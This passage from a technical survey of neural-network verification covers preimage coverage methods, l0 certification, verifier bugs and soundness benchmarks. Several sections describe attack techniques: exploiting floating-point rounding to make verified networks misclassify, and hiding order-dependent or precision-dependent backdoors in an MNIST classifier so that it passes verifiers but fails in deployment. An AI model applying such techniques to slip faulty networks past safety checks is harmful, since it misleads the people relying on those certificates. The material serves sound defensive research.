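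PREMAP2 covers only part of the pixel space. Björklund and colleagues placed a rectangular patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels on an image, let the pixels in the patch take any colour and kept the rest fixed. The domain D therefore has 27 to 108 varying inputs instead of 3,072. The table shows how often each method reached 90% coverage within ten minutes on images of traffic signs. ProbSpec is another preimage method, which splits only on inputs.

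| Network | Cases | ProbSpec | PREMAP | PREMAP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | all | 29% | 50% | 85% |
| Fully connected | needing at least one split | 4% | 32% | 79% |
| Convolutional | all | 13% | 36% | 70% |
| Convolutional | needing at least one split | 5% | 30% | 68% |

In a fully connected network, each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. The convolutional network has fewer parameters than the fully connected one but was harder to cover, mainly because it has more neurons that can switch.

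Reaching 90% coverage does not rule out a patch attack. Most ways of colouring a small patch leave the label unchanged, so C often fills nearly all of D. Even then, an attacker needs only one colouring that changes the label and can search for it. The coverage figure is more relevant to accidental damage, such as dirt on a sign, although real dirt doesn't produce all colourings equally often.

The estimated size of C can also show which parts of an image matter. Björklund and colleagues moved a 4 × 4 patch across a speed-limit sign and, at each position, estimated the share of its colourings that were safe. The share was slightly lower near the digit 5, which distinguishes this sign from other speed-limit signs.

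### Counting likely inputs more heavily

Coverage by volume treats every input in D as equally likely. PREMAP2 lets the user give each input x a weight w(x), which can represent its probability or importance. Coverage is then the total weight of the safe samples inside the polytopes, divided by the total weight of all safe samples. The weights affect which subdomain PREMAP2 refines next, but not the proof that a polytope is safe.

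In the small network, the box along the bottom and the box on the left each cover 60% of C by volume. Suppose inputs with x₂ below 1 are ten times as likely as other inputs. The bottom arm of C then has a weight of 30, and the rest of the left arm has a weight of 2. By weight, the bottom box covers 30/32 of C, or 94%, and the left box covers 12/32, or 37.5%.

Uneven weights make the estimate less reliable, because a few samples can dominate it. Björklund and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size,

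(Σw)² / Σw²,

where both sums run over all samples. With the weights above, 2,000 samples are worth about 940 equally weighted ones. They suggest that an effective size below 1% of the real one would call for a very large number of samples. Without weights, 2,000 samples usually gave 90% confidence intervals less than one percentage point wide.

One test used PREMAP2, with weights from a statistical model of the population, to check whether a network that predicts high incomes treats men and women alike. PREMAP2 bounded the share of women predicted to have a high income between 51.1% and 53.2%, and the share of men between 66.9% and 68.5%. The gap is therefore at least 13.7 percentage points, apart from sampling error. This error was not negligible, because the effective sample size was only 4% to 7% of the actual one and the bounds varied by one to three percentage points between runs.

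### Accepting a small share of errors

PREMAP and PREMAP2 approximate C because computing it exactly is too hard in general. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into a network whose unsafe inputs correspond one-to-one with the formula's solutions, and counting those solutions is a standard #P-complete problem.

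The result concerns exact counts, but random sampling can still estimate what share of D is safe. It is much harder to describe where the safe inputs are and prove that the described region contains no unsafe inputs.

RF-ProVe, which Marzari and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, gives up the proof. It looks for boxes that are almost entirely safe:

1. Run the network on 20,000 random inputs and record which are safe.
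2. Train many small decision trees on these samples. Each tree repeatedly cuts the domain along one input, so it divides D into boxes.
3. Keep the boxes in which every sample was safe.
4. Test each of these boxes with n new random inputs, unless it already contains at least n samples. Reject it if any of the new inputs is unsafe.
5. Stop when the estimated coverage reaches the target.

The number of test inputs follows from a short calculation. If the safe share of a box is less than R, the probability that n random inputs are all safe is less than Rⁿ. To keep this probability below δ, we need

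n ≥ ln(δ)/ln(R).

Marzari and colleagues chose R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, so n is about 1,380. A box that is less than 99.5% safe therefore has less than one chance in a thousand of passing.

A box that passes RF-ProVe's random test can still contain adversarial points, so passing is not a sound proof that the box is safe. For example, the box [0, 1.001] × [0, 3] in the small network includes a thin adversarial strip that fills 0.07% of its area. All 1,380 random inputs would miss the strip about 40% of the time, but an attacker who knows the network's gradient could find it easily.

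The confidence level also applies to each box separately. If RF-ProVe tests 1,000 bad boxes, we should expect up to one to pass. Dividing δ by the number of boxes corrects for this, and n grows only with the logarithm of the number of boxes. For 1,024 boxes, n rises from about 1,380 to about 2,760.

Two other steps weaken the guarantee. RF-ProVe accepts a box without new samples if at least n of the original samples fall inside it, but the trees used those samples to set the box's sides, so they are not an independent test. The boxes can also overlap. If two boxes share most of their safe points but have different unsafe ones, the unsafe fraction of their union can be almost twice that of either box.

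Marzari and colleagues compared RF-ProVe with ε-ProVe, an earlier sampling method that uses a single tree, and with both PREMAP and an exact method. The table covers two tasks, each with a target coverage of 90%. The first is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and the second is Dubinsrejoin, an aerospace control task.

| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Unsafe share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
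| Collision avoidance | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0 | 6,352 s |
| Collision avoidance | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0 | 12.8 s |
| Collision avoidance | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| Collision avoidance | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0 | 656 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

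On the collision-avoidance task, RF-ProVe needed as many regions as PREMAP and was about 40 times as fast. However, PREMAP took only 13 seconds and its regions contain no adversarial points, so the time saved is hardly worth the lost guarantee. The case for RF-ProVe is stronger on Dubinsrejoin, where PREMAP missed the target despite using more than seven times as many regions. Testing the boxes with new inputs was essential there, since RF-ProVe otherwise returned 308 boxes with an unsafe share of 3.4%.

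The table doesn't include PREMAP2. Björklund and colleagues tested it and the original PREMAP on a different range of Dubinsrejoin inputs. They used only neuron splits, though they note that input splits may suit this task better. PREMAP2 reached 46.5% coverage in ten minutes, and the original PREMAP reached none.

### Guaranteed coverage in many dimensions

Marzari and colleagues also prove a lower limit on RF-ProVe's coverage. They assume that C consists of separate boxes whose sides are all at least k times as long as the finest cell the trees can distinguish. A box aligned with this grid may lose up to one cell at each end of every side, so it keeps at least (k − 2)/k of each side's length. With N inputs, the guaranteed coverage is therefore

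((k − 2)/k)ᴺ.

The trees in the experiments were up to five cuts deep. In Marzari and colleagues' analysis, this makes the finest cell 1/32 of the domain's width, so k is at most 32.

| Inputs (N) | Guaranteed coverage, k = 10 | Guaranteed coverage, k = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 88% |
| 5 | 33% | 72% |
| 10 | 11% | 52% |
| 784 | about 10⁻⁷⁶ | about 10⁻²² |

The theorem also requires enough training samples to put at least n of them in every cell with high probability. With two inputs there are 32² = 1,024 cells, so this takes more than 1.4 million samples. The experiments used 20,000, so their coverage figures are measurements that the theorem does not guarantee. The assumption that C consists of boxes is also restrictive, because although it holds for the L-shaped region, most networks have sloping decision boundaries.

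### Covering changes to a few pixels

Boxes can also cover l0 balls, which ordinary balls describe poorly. The l0 distance between two images is the number of pixels that differ, however large the differences are, so an l0 ball of radius t contains every image we can make by changing at most t pixels to any values. This ball has no volume, so covering it means including every such image, not filling a share of C.

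With t = 1, the l0 ball around (0.5, 0.5) in the small network is a cross made up of the points of D with x₁ = 0.5 or x₂ = 0.5. Every point on the cross is safe, since one of its inputs is still 0.5. But the smallest convex region containing the cross fills half of D and includes adversarial points such as (1.2, 1.2), so a single linear bound can't prove the whole cross safe. If we treat its two lines as separate flat boxes, one linear bound is enough for each.

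A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, far too many to check separately. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two l0 verifiers, CALZONE and CoVerD, that instead check larger sets of pixels, called blocks. They choose the blocks so that every set of t pixels lies in at least one of them. For example, each of the six pairs among pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8 lies in at least one of the blocks {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}.

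For each block of pixels, the verifier checks the box in which all of them vary freely. If every box is safe, so is the l0 ball. A box can fail even if it contains no adversarial image within the l0 ball, because it allows more than t pixels to change. When a box fails, the verifier divides its block into smaller ones, and it uses a mixed-integer program once a block has only t pixels.

In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) reduced this waste by computing linear bounds for at most t changes within each block. They show that the smallest convex region containing an l0 ball is the intersection of its bounding box and a polytope that resembles an l1 ball. Using this region instead of the full box made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest problems.

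FocusBranch, Deng and colleagues' own method, also uses blocks but doesn't require all the changed pixels to lie in one. For example, it can require at least two of five changed pixels to be in a chosen set and let the other three be anywhere. Proving this case safe covers many combinations. If the proof fails, FocusBranch shrinks the set or fixes the position of another changed pixel.

Deng and colleagues tested the three methods on 11 networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. They left out images with a known adversarial example within the allowed number of pixel changes. With five changed pixels and a limit of 30 minutes per image, FocusBranch verified 641 of the 740 remaining cases. CoVerD verified 100, and its version with Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's bounds verified 375. Some of FocusBranch's advantage comes from processing many cases in parallel.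 With six changed pixels, it verified 57% of the cases, down from 87% with five.

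## What can make a verified region wrong?

Even a sound method can report a region as safe when it contains an adversarial point. Its proof applies to an exact mathematical function, but the verifier rounds its calculations, its code may contain bugs, and the network in use may compute something slightly different from that function. Radii from a local solver and boxes checked only by sampling have not been proved safe even for the exact function.

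### Why the largest ball is the most exposed

In the small network with f = 1 − min(x₁, x₂), the largest l∞ ball around (0.5, 0.5) has radius 0.5. Its surface touches the adversarial point (1, 1), where the margin is zero, so points inside the ball near (1, 1) can have arbitrarily small margins. At (0.999999, 0.999999), for example, an error of one millionth in the computed margin could change the verdict.

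If we shrink the radius to 0.49, both coordinates stay below 0.99, so throughout the ball

f > 1 − 0.99 = 0.01.

The verdict now survives any error of up to 0.01. In exchange, the ball's area falls by 4%, from 1 to 0.98² = 0.9604.

How much margin we gain by reducing the radius depends on the network. If we divided the output by 1,000, every ball and every verdict would stay the same, but the same cut in radius would gain a margin of only 0.00001. It is safer, then, to fix the margin than the cut in radius. We choose a number η larger than the total numerical error and search for the largest ball on which f is at least η. The difficult part is finding a reliable bound on that error.

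### Rounding in the network and the solver

Networks often run on 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant decimal digits, and the computer rounds after every operation. This rounding can cause a failure inside the largest ball around (2, 0.5), which also has radius 0.5. The point (2, 1 − 2⁻²⁴) lies inside that ball and has a true margin of 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. But the second neuron's sum, 1 + 2⁻²⁴, rounds to 1, so the computed margin is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, which counts as a failure.

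Rounding errors in this network stay below a millionth everywhere in D, so they cannot invalidate a ball of radius 0.49. The margin would be much smaller in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which a single rounding can shift a number between 2 and 4 by almost 0.008.

The verifier has rounding errors of its own, and a mixed-integer solver also accepts solutions that violate constraints by up to a small tolerance. Some errors are harmless. If the solver counts (0.999999, 0.999999) as adversarial, it returns a radius of 0.499999, which is slightly too small but valid. The dangerous errors remove real inputs from the problem, for example by making a neuron's bounds slightly too narrow, so the solver can miss the nearest adversarial point.

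Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can find such failures systematically. They tested MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier from Tjeng and colleagues, on small image networks, with l∞ balls of radius 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. For each image, they proceeded as follows:

1. They dimmed the image until the verifier could only just prove the ball around it safe.
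2. They used the verifier to find a point in the ball where the margin was close to its minimum.
3. They made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixels of that point, staying inside the ball, until the running network gave a different label.

They ran each network with five implementations of its convolutional layers, all from the standard library PyTorch. With 32 images from each dataset, this made 320 cases, and the attack succeeded in 82. Winograd, a fast implementation with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the successes.

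Jia and Rinard dimmed the images to obtain balls that barely pass verification. A search for the largest ball around each centre already produces such balls, so an attacker would not need to dim the images.

Looser bounds gave some protection. CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses linear bounds, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images safe but none of the dimmed ones. However, Jia and Rinard could also get a false proof from CROWN when they designed the network themselves.

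They warn against verifying a radius of 0.1 and then claiming 0.09999, because an arbitrary cut guarantees nothing without a bound on the error. They discuss three more rigorous remedies:

| Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solve the mixed-integer program in exact arithmetic | Probably too slow, and the network in use must also compute exactly, which common libraries don't support |
| Round every lower bound down and every upper bound up | Looser bounds, and a proof tied to one implementation of the network |
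| Restrict weights and neuron outputs to multiples of fixed steps | A coarser network, and fewer established methods for training it to be robust |

The last remedy can remove rounding error completely. If the neuron outputs are multiples of s₀ and the weights are multiples of s₁, every weighted sum should be a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as the error in the computed sum is less than half of s₀s₁, rounding it to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum.

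### When the deployed network is a different function

Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. Reordering the sum as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

An attacker can use this to make a network behave differently once deployed. Let d be the result of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, and take the margin

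F = f − 10(1 − d).

In exact arithmetic d is 1, so F equals f and every ball verified for f is also correct for F. A computer that adds from left to right in 64-bit arithmetic gets d = 0, so F = f − 10, which is negative everywhere in D. Shrinking the ball doesn't help, because the error is 10 at every input.

Szász and colleagues hid sums of this kind in an MNIST network that its developers had trained to be robust. The backdoored networks were right on 98.11% of the test images in some environments and on 0.11% in others. For one of them, which reacts to the order of addition, the number of images processed at once was sometimes enough to make the difference:

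| Library and hardware | One image at a time | Ten at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |

Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier configurations on 100 test images. A verifier that covered every possible deployment would have certified none of them. All ten configurations passed this test for the network in the table, but all ten failed it for a network that reacts to numerical precision and for the hardest of the order-dependent networks. The precision failure is more worrying in practice, because none of the environments they tried triggered the hardest order-dependent backdoor.

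The backdoors in these networks are deliberate, and they matter to anyone who relies on verification to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier. Someone who trains a network honestly is more likely to face the small errors that Jia and Rinard exploited.

Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not solve this problem, because the verifier would still analyse the wrong function. Szász and colleagues expect a practical solution to need strong assumptions about the deployment. If the precision, the rounding rules and the order of operations are all fixed, interval bounds computed in the same order are sound for the deployed network. The certificate then covers only that environment, so a new graphics card or a different batch size could invalidate it. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the lowest result is NP-hard, so covering every possible order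 would probably take a great deal of computation.

Since 2026, the yearly verification contest has checked every counterexample with the same version of one program on a CPU. This makes the verdicts reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the decision boundary could get a different verdict with different software or hardware.

### Bugs and hidden counterexamples

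Bugs can cause much larger errors than rounding. If a verifier wrongly answers "unsafe", anyone can expose the mistake by running the network on the supposed counterexample. A wrong "safe" is harder to detect because it comes with no input to test. Researchers usually compare the answers of several tools, but this misses the error if no tool can find a counterexample. In the 2023 contest, the verifier Marabou answered "safe" on every problem in a vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool could refute it. The organisers later traced the answers to a problem with an external solver.

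Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test for such cases by planting adversarial points that are hard to find. They trained small networks to give a wrong label at chosen points and the right label at any other point that an attack found nearby. They attacked each ball with up to 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and a second suite of attacks, and kept only the planted points that survived. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. They also included balls with no planted points so that developers couldn't assume every ball was unsafe.

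Three of the four verifiers tested reported some unsafe balls as safe. On one network, α,β-CROWN reported all nine unsafe balls as safe. The cause was a bug in a library that it shares with NeuralSAT, another of the three. Some layers average small patches of an image, and the library treated these patches as if they never overlapped. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Tools that share code can therefore agree on a wrong answer. The third verifier was the 2023 version of Marabou, whose developers suspected its connection to the Gurobi solver but had not found the cause.

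The planted points are hard to find because they lie in very small unsafe regions. The nearest correctly classified point was on average 0.0003 away in one network, with balls of radius 0.5, and 0.0007 away in another, with balls of radius 0.2. The planted points also lie at least 98% of the way to the surface, so cutting the radius by 3% would exclude all of them. They are near the surface because of how Zhou and colleagues placed them, and a real bug could cause an adversarial point anywhere in the ball to be missed.

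The benchmark's main limitation is that its networks are small and artificial, so it can miss bugs that appear only in larger ones. It also can't test a tool's soundness on problems where the tool runs out of time. The 2025 contest adopted a version of the benchmark in which every problem has a counterexample, and Kaulen and colleagues treat any "safe" answer on it as a likely bug.

In the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. Agate, an early and unfinished tool, had 955 of these errors, NeuralSAT had 94, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. The totals don't show how many were false "safe" answers, which are the errors that would make a verified region wrong.

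### Balls that are known to be safe

When a verifier fails to prove a ball safe, it is often unclear whether the network or the verifier is at fault. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, May 2026) constructs 225 problems in which the ball is designed to be safe, so any answer other than "safe" is the verifier's failure.

One construction uses pairs of neurons whose input sums always add up to the same positive number, such as t + 1 and 1 − t. At least one of these two is always 1 or more, so they can never both be off. The network takes the larger output from each pair and uses the smallest of these as the correct label's score. All other scores are zero, so the network is safe for every input. But a verifier that bounds each neuron separately can't rule out both neurons in a pair being off without splitting the problem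 into cases.

The researchers gave five verifiers ten minutes per problem on a server with 32 CPU cores:

| Verifier | "Safe" (correct) | "Unsafe" (wrong) | Undecided | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the wrong answers to numerical tolerances. Several verifiers returned "unsafe" when the radius was 0.999 times the exact robust radius. In a search for the largest ball, this mistake would make the resulting ball slightly too small but still safe.

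Balls close to the maximum size also take longer to verify. In one test series, Troxell and colleagues placed each centre 0.02 from a known point on the decision boundary and gave α,β-CROWN five minutes per ball. It proved all five balls of radius 0.015 safe, four of radius 0.019 and one of radius 0.0199. A safety margin can therefore save computing time as well as protect against rounding errors.

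Some of the labels are less certain. Of the 225 problems, 22 use networks built from polynomials. For these, and for the separate series with centres 0.02 from the boundary, Troxell and colleagues searched for a decision boundary inside the ball from 50 random starts and accepted the ball if they found none. Such a search gives strong evidence, but not proof, that the ball contains no boundary. Another 31 labels depend on a mixed-integer solver's value for the exact radius, so they are subject to its tolerances.

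Only a test that includes unsafe balls can expose a false "safe". Troxell and colleagues used balls slightly larger than the exact radius, which are unsafe, and found a bug in a verifier they do not name. A verifier has to rule out every wrong label, but under certain settings this one appeared to return only the result for the last label it checked. If the network could mistake a 7 for a 3 inside the ball but not for a 9, and the verifier checked 9 last, it would return "safe". The developers have fixed the bug.

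### Proofs that a program can check

Testing a verifier can reveal bugs but can't show that none remain. Some verifiers therefore output a proof with each "safe" answer, and a separate, simpler program checks it. Researchers have built a formally verified checker for Marabou's proofs. A bug in the main verifier can then produce a false certificate only if the checker accepts a faulty proof.

Producing and checking a proof adds work for every answer, and Zhou and colleagues note that the approach is tied to particular verifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs of "safe" answers as a longer-term goal for the contest. A search for one ball needs only one proof, for the final radius, while a cover needs one for every ball. A proof about the exact function still doesn't apply to a deployed network that computes something else.

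Another approach is to prove in advance that part of the verifier works correctly. In November 2026, *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* did this for VERAPAK, which divides a box into smaller boxes until it can classify each one or runs out of time. A mistake in the division could make it miss adversarial points. Suppose we cut the box [0, 1.2] × [0, 1.2] of inputs to the small network into four equal squares. All the adversarial points lie in the top right square, so if the program left out that square, it would report the whole box as safe.

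The study proves that the smaller boxes stay inside the original, overlap only at their edges and have the same total volume as the original. It also proves that the process eventually stops, because computer numbers have limited precision and so no interval can be divided forever. This limit is very weak in practice. An interval of length 3 could be halved about 151 times, so two inputs could in principle produce 2³⁰² boxes.

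The proof took about 400 lines in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, compared with about 100 for the algorithm alone. A desktop computer checks it in just over two minutes. The proof covers only the division of boxes and assumes that the verifiers VERAPAK calls are sound and that an external sorting function works correctly.

The proof also uses exact real numbers, whereas VERAPAK is a Python program that rounds. The researchers ran the Python code on 100,000 generated boxes and found no violation of the proved properties. These tests allowed for small rounding differences, so they would not detect very narrow gaps between boxes. Such gaps can occur when the published algorithm is run in 64-bit arithmetic. For example, when it divides the interval from 0 to 1 into ten parts, the sixth part ends at 0.6 and the seventh begins at 0.6000000000000001. No 64-bit number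 lies between these two values, so an input stored in that format can't fall into the gap.
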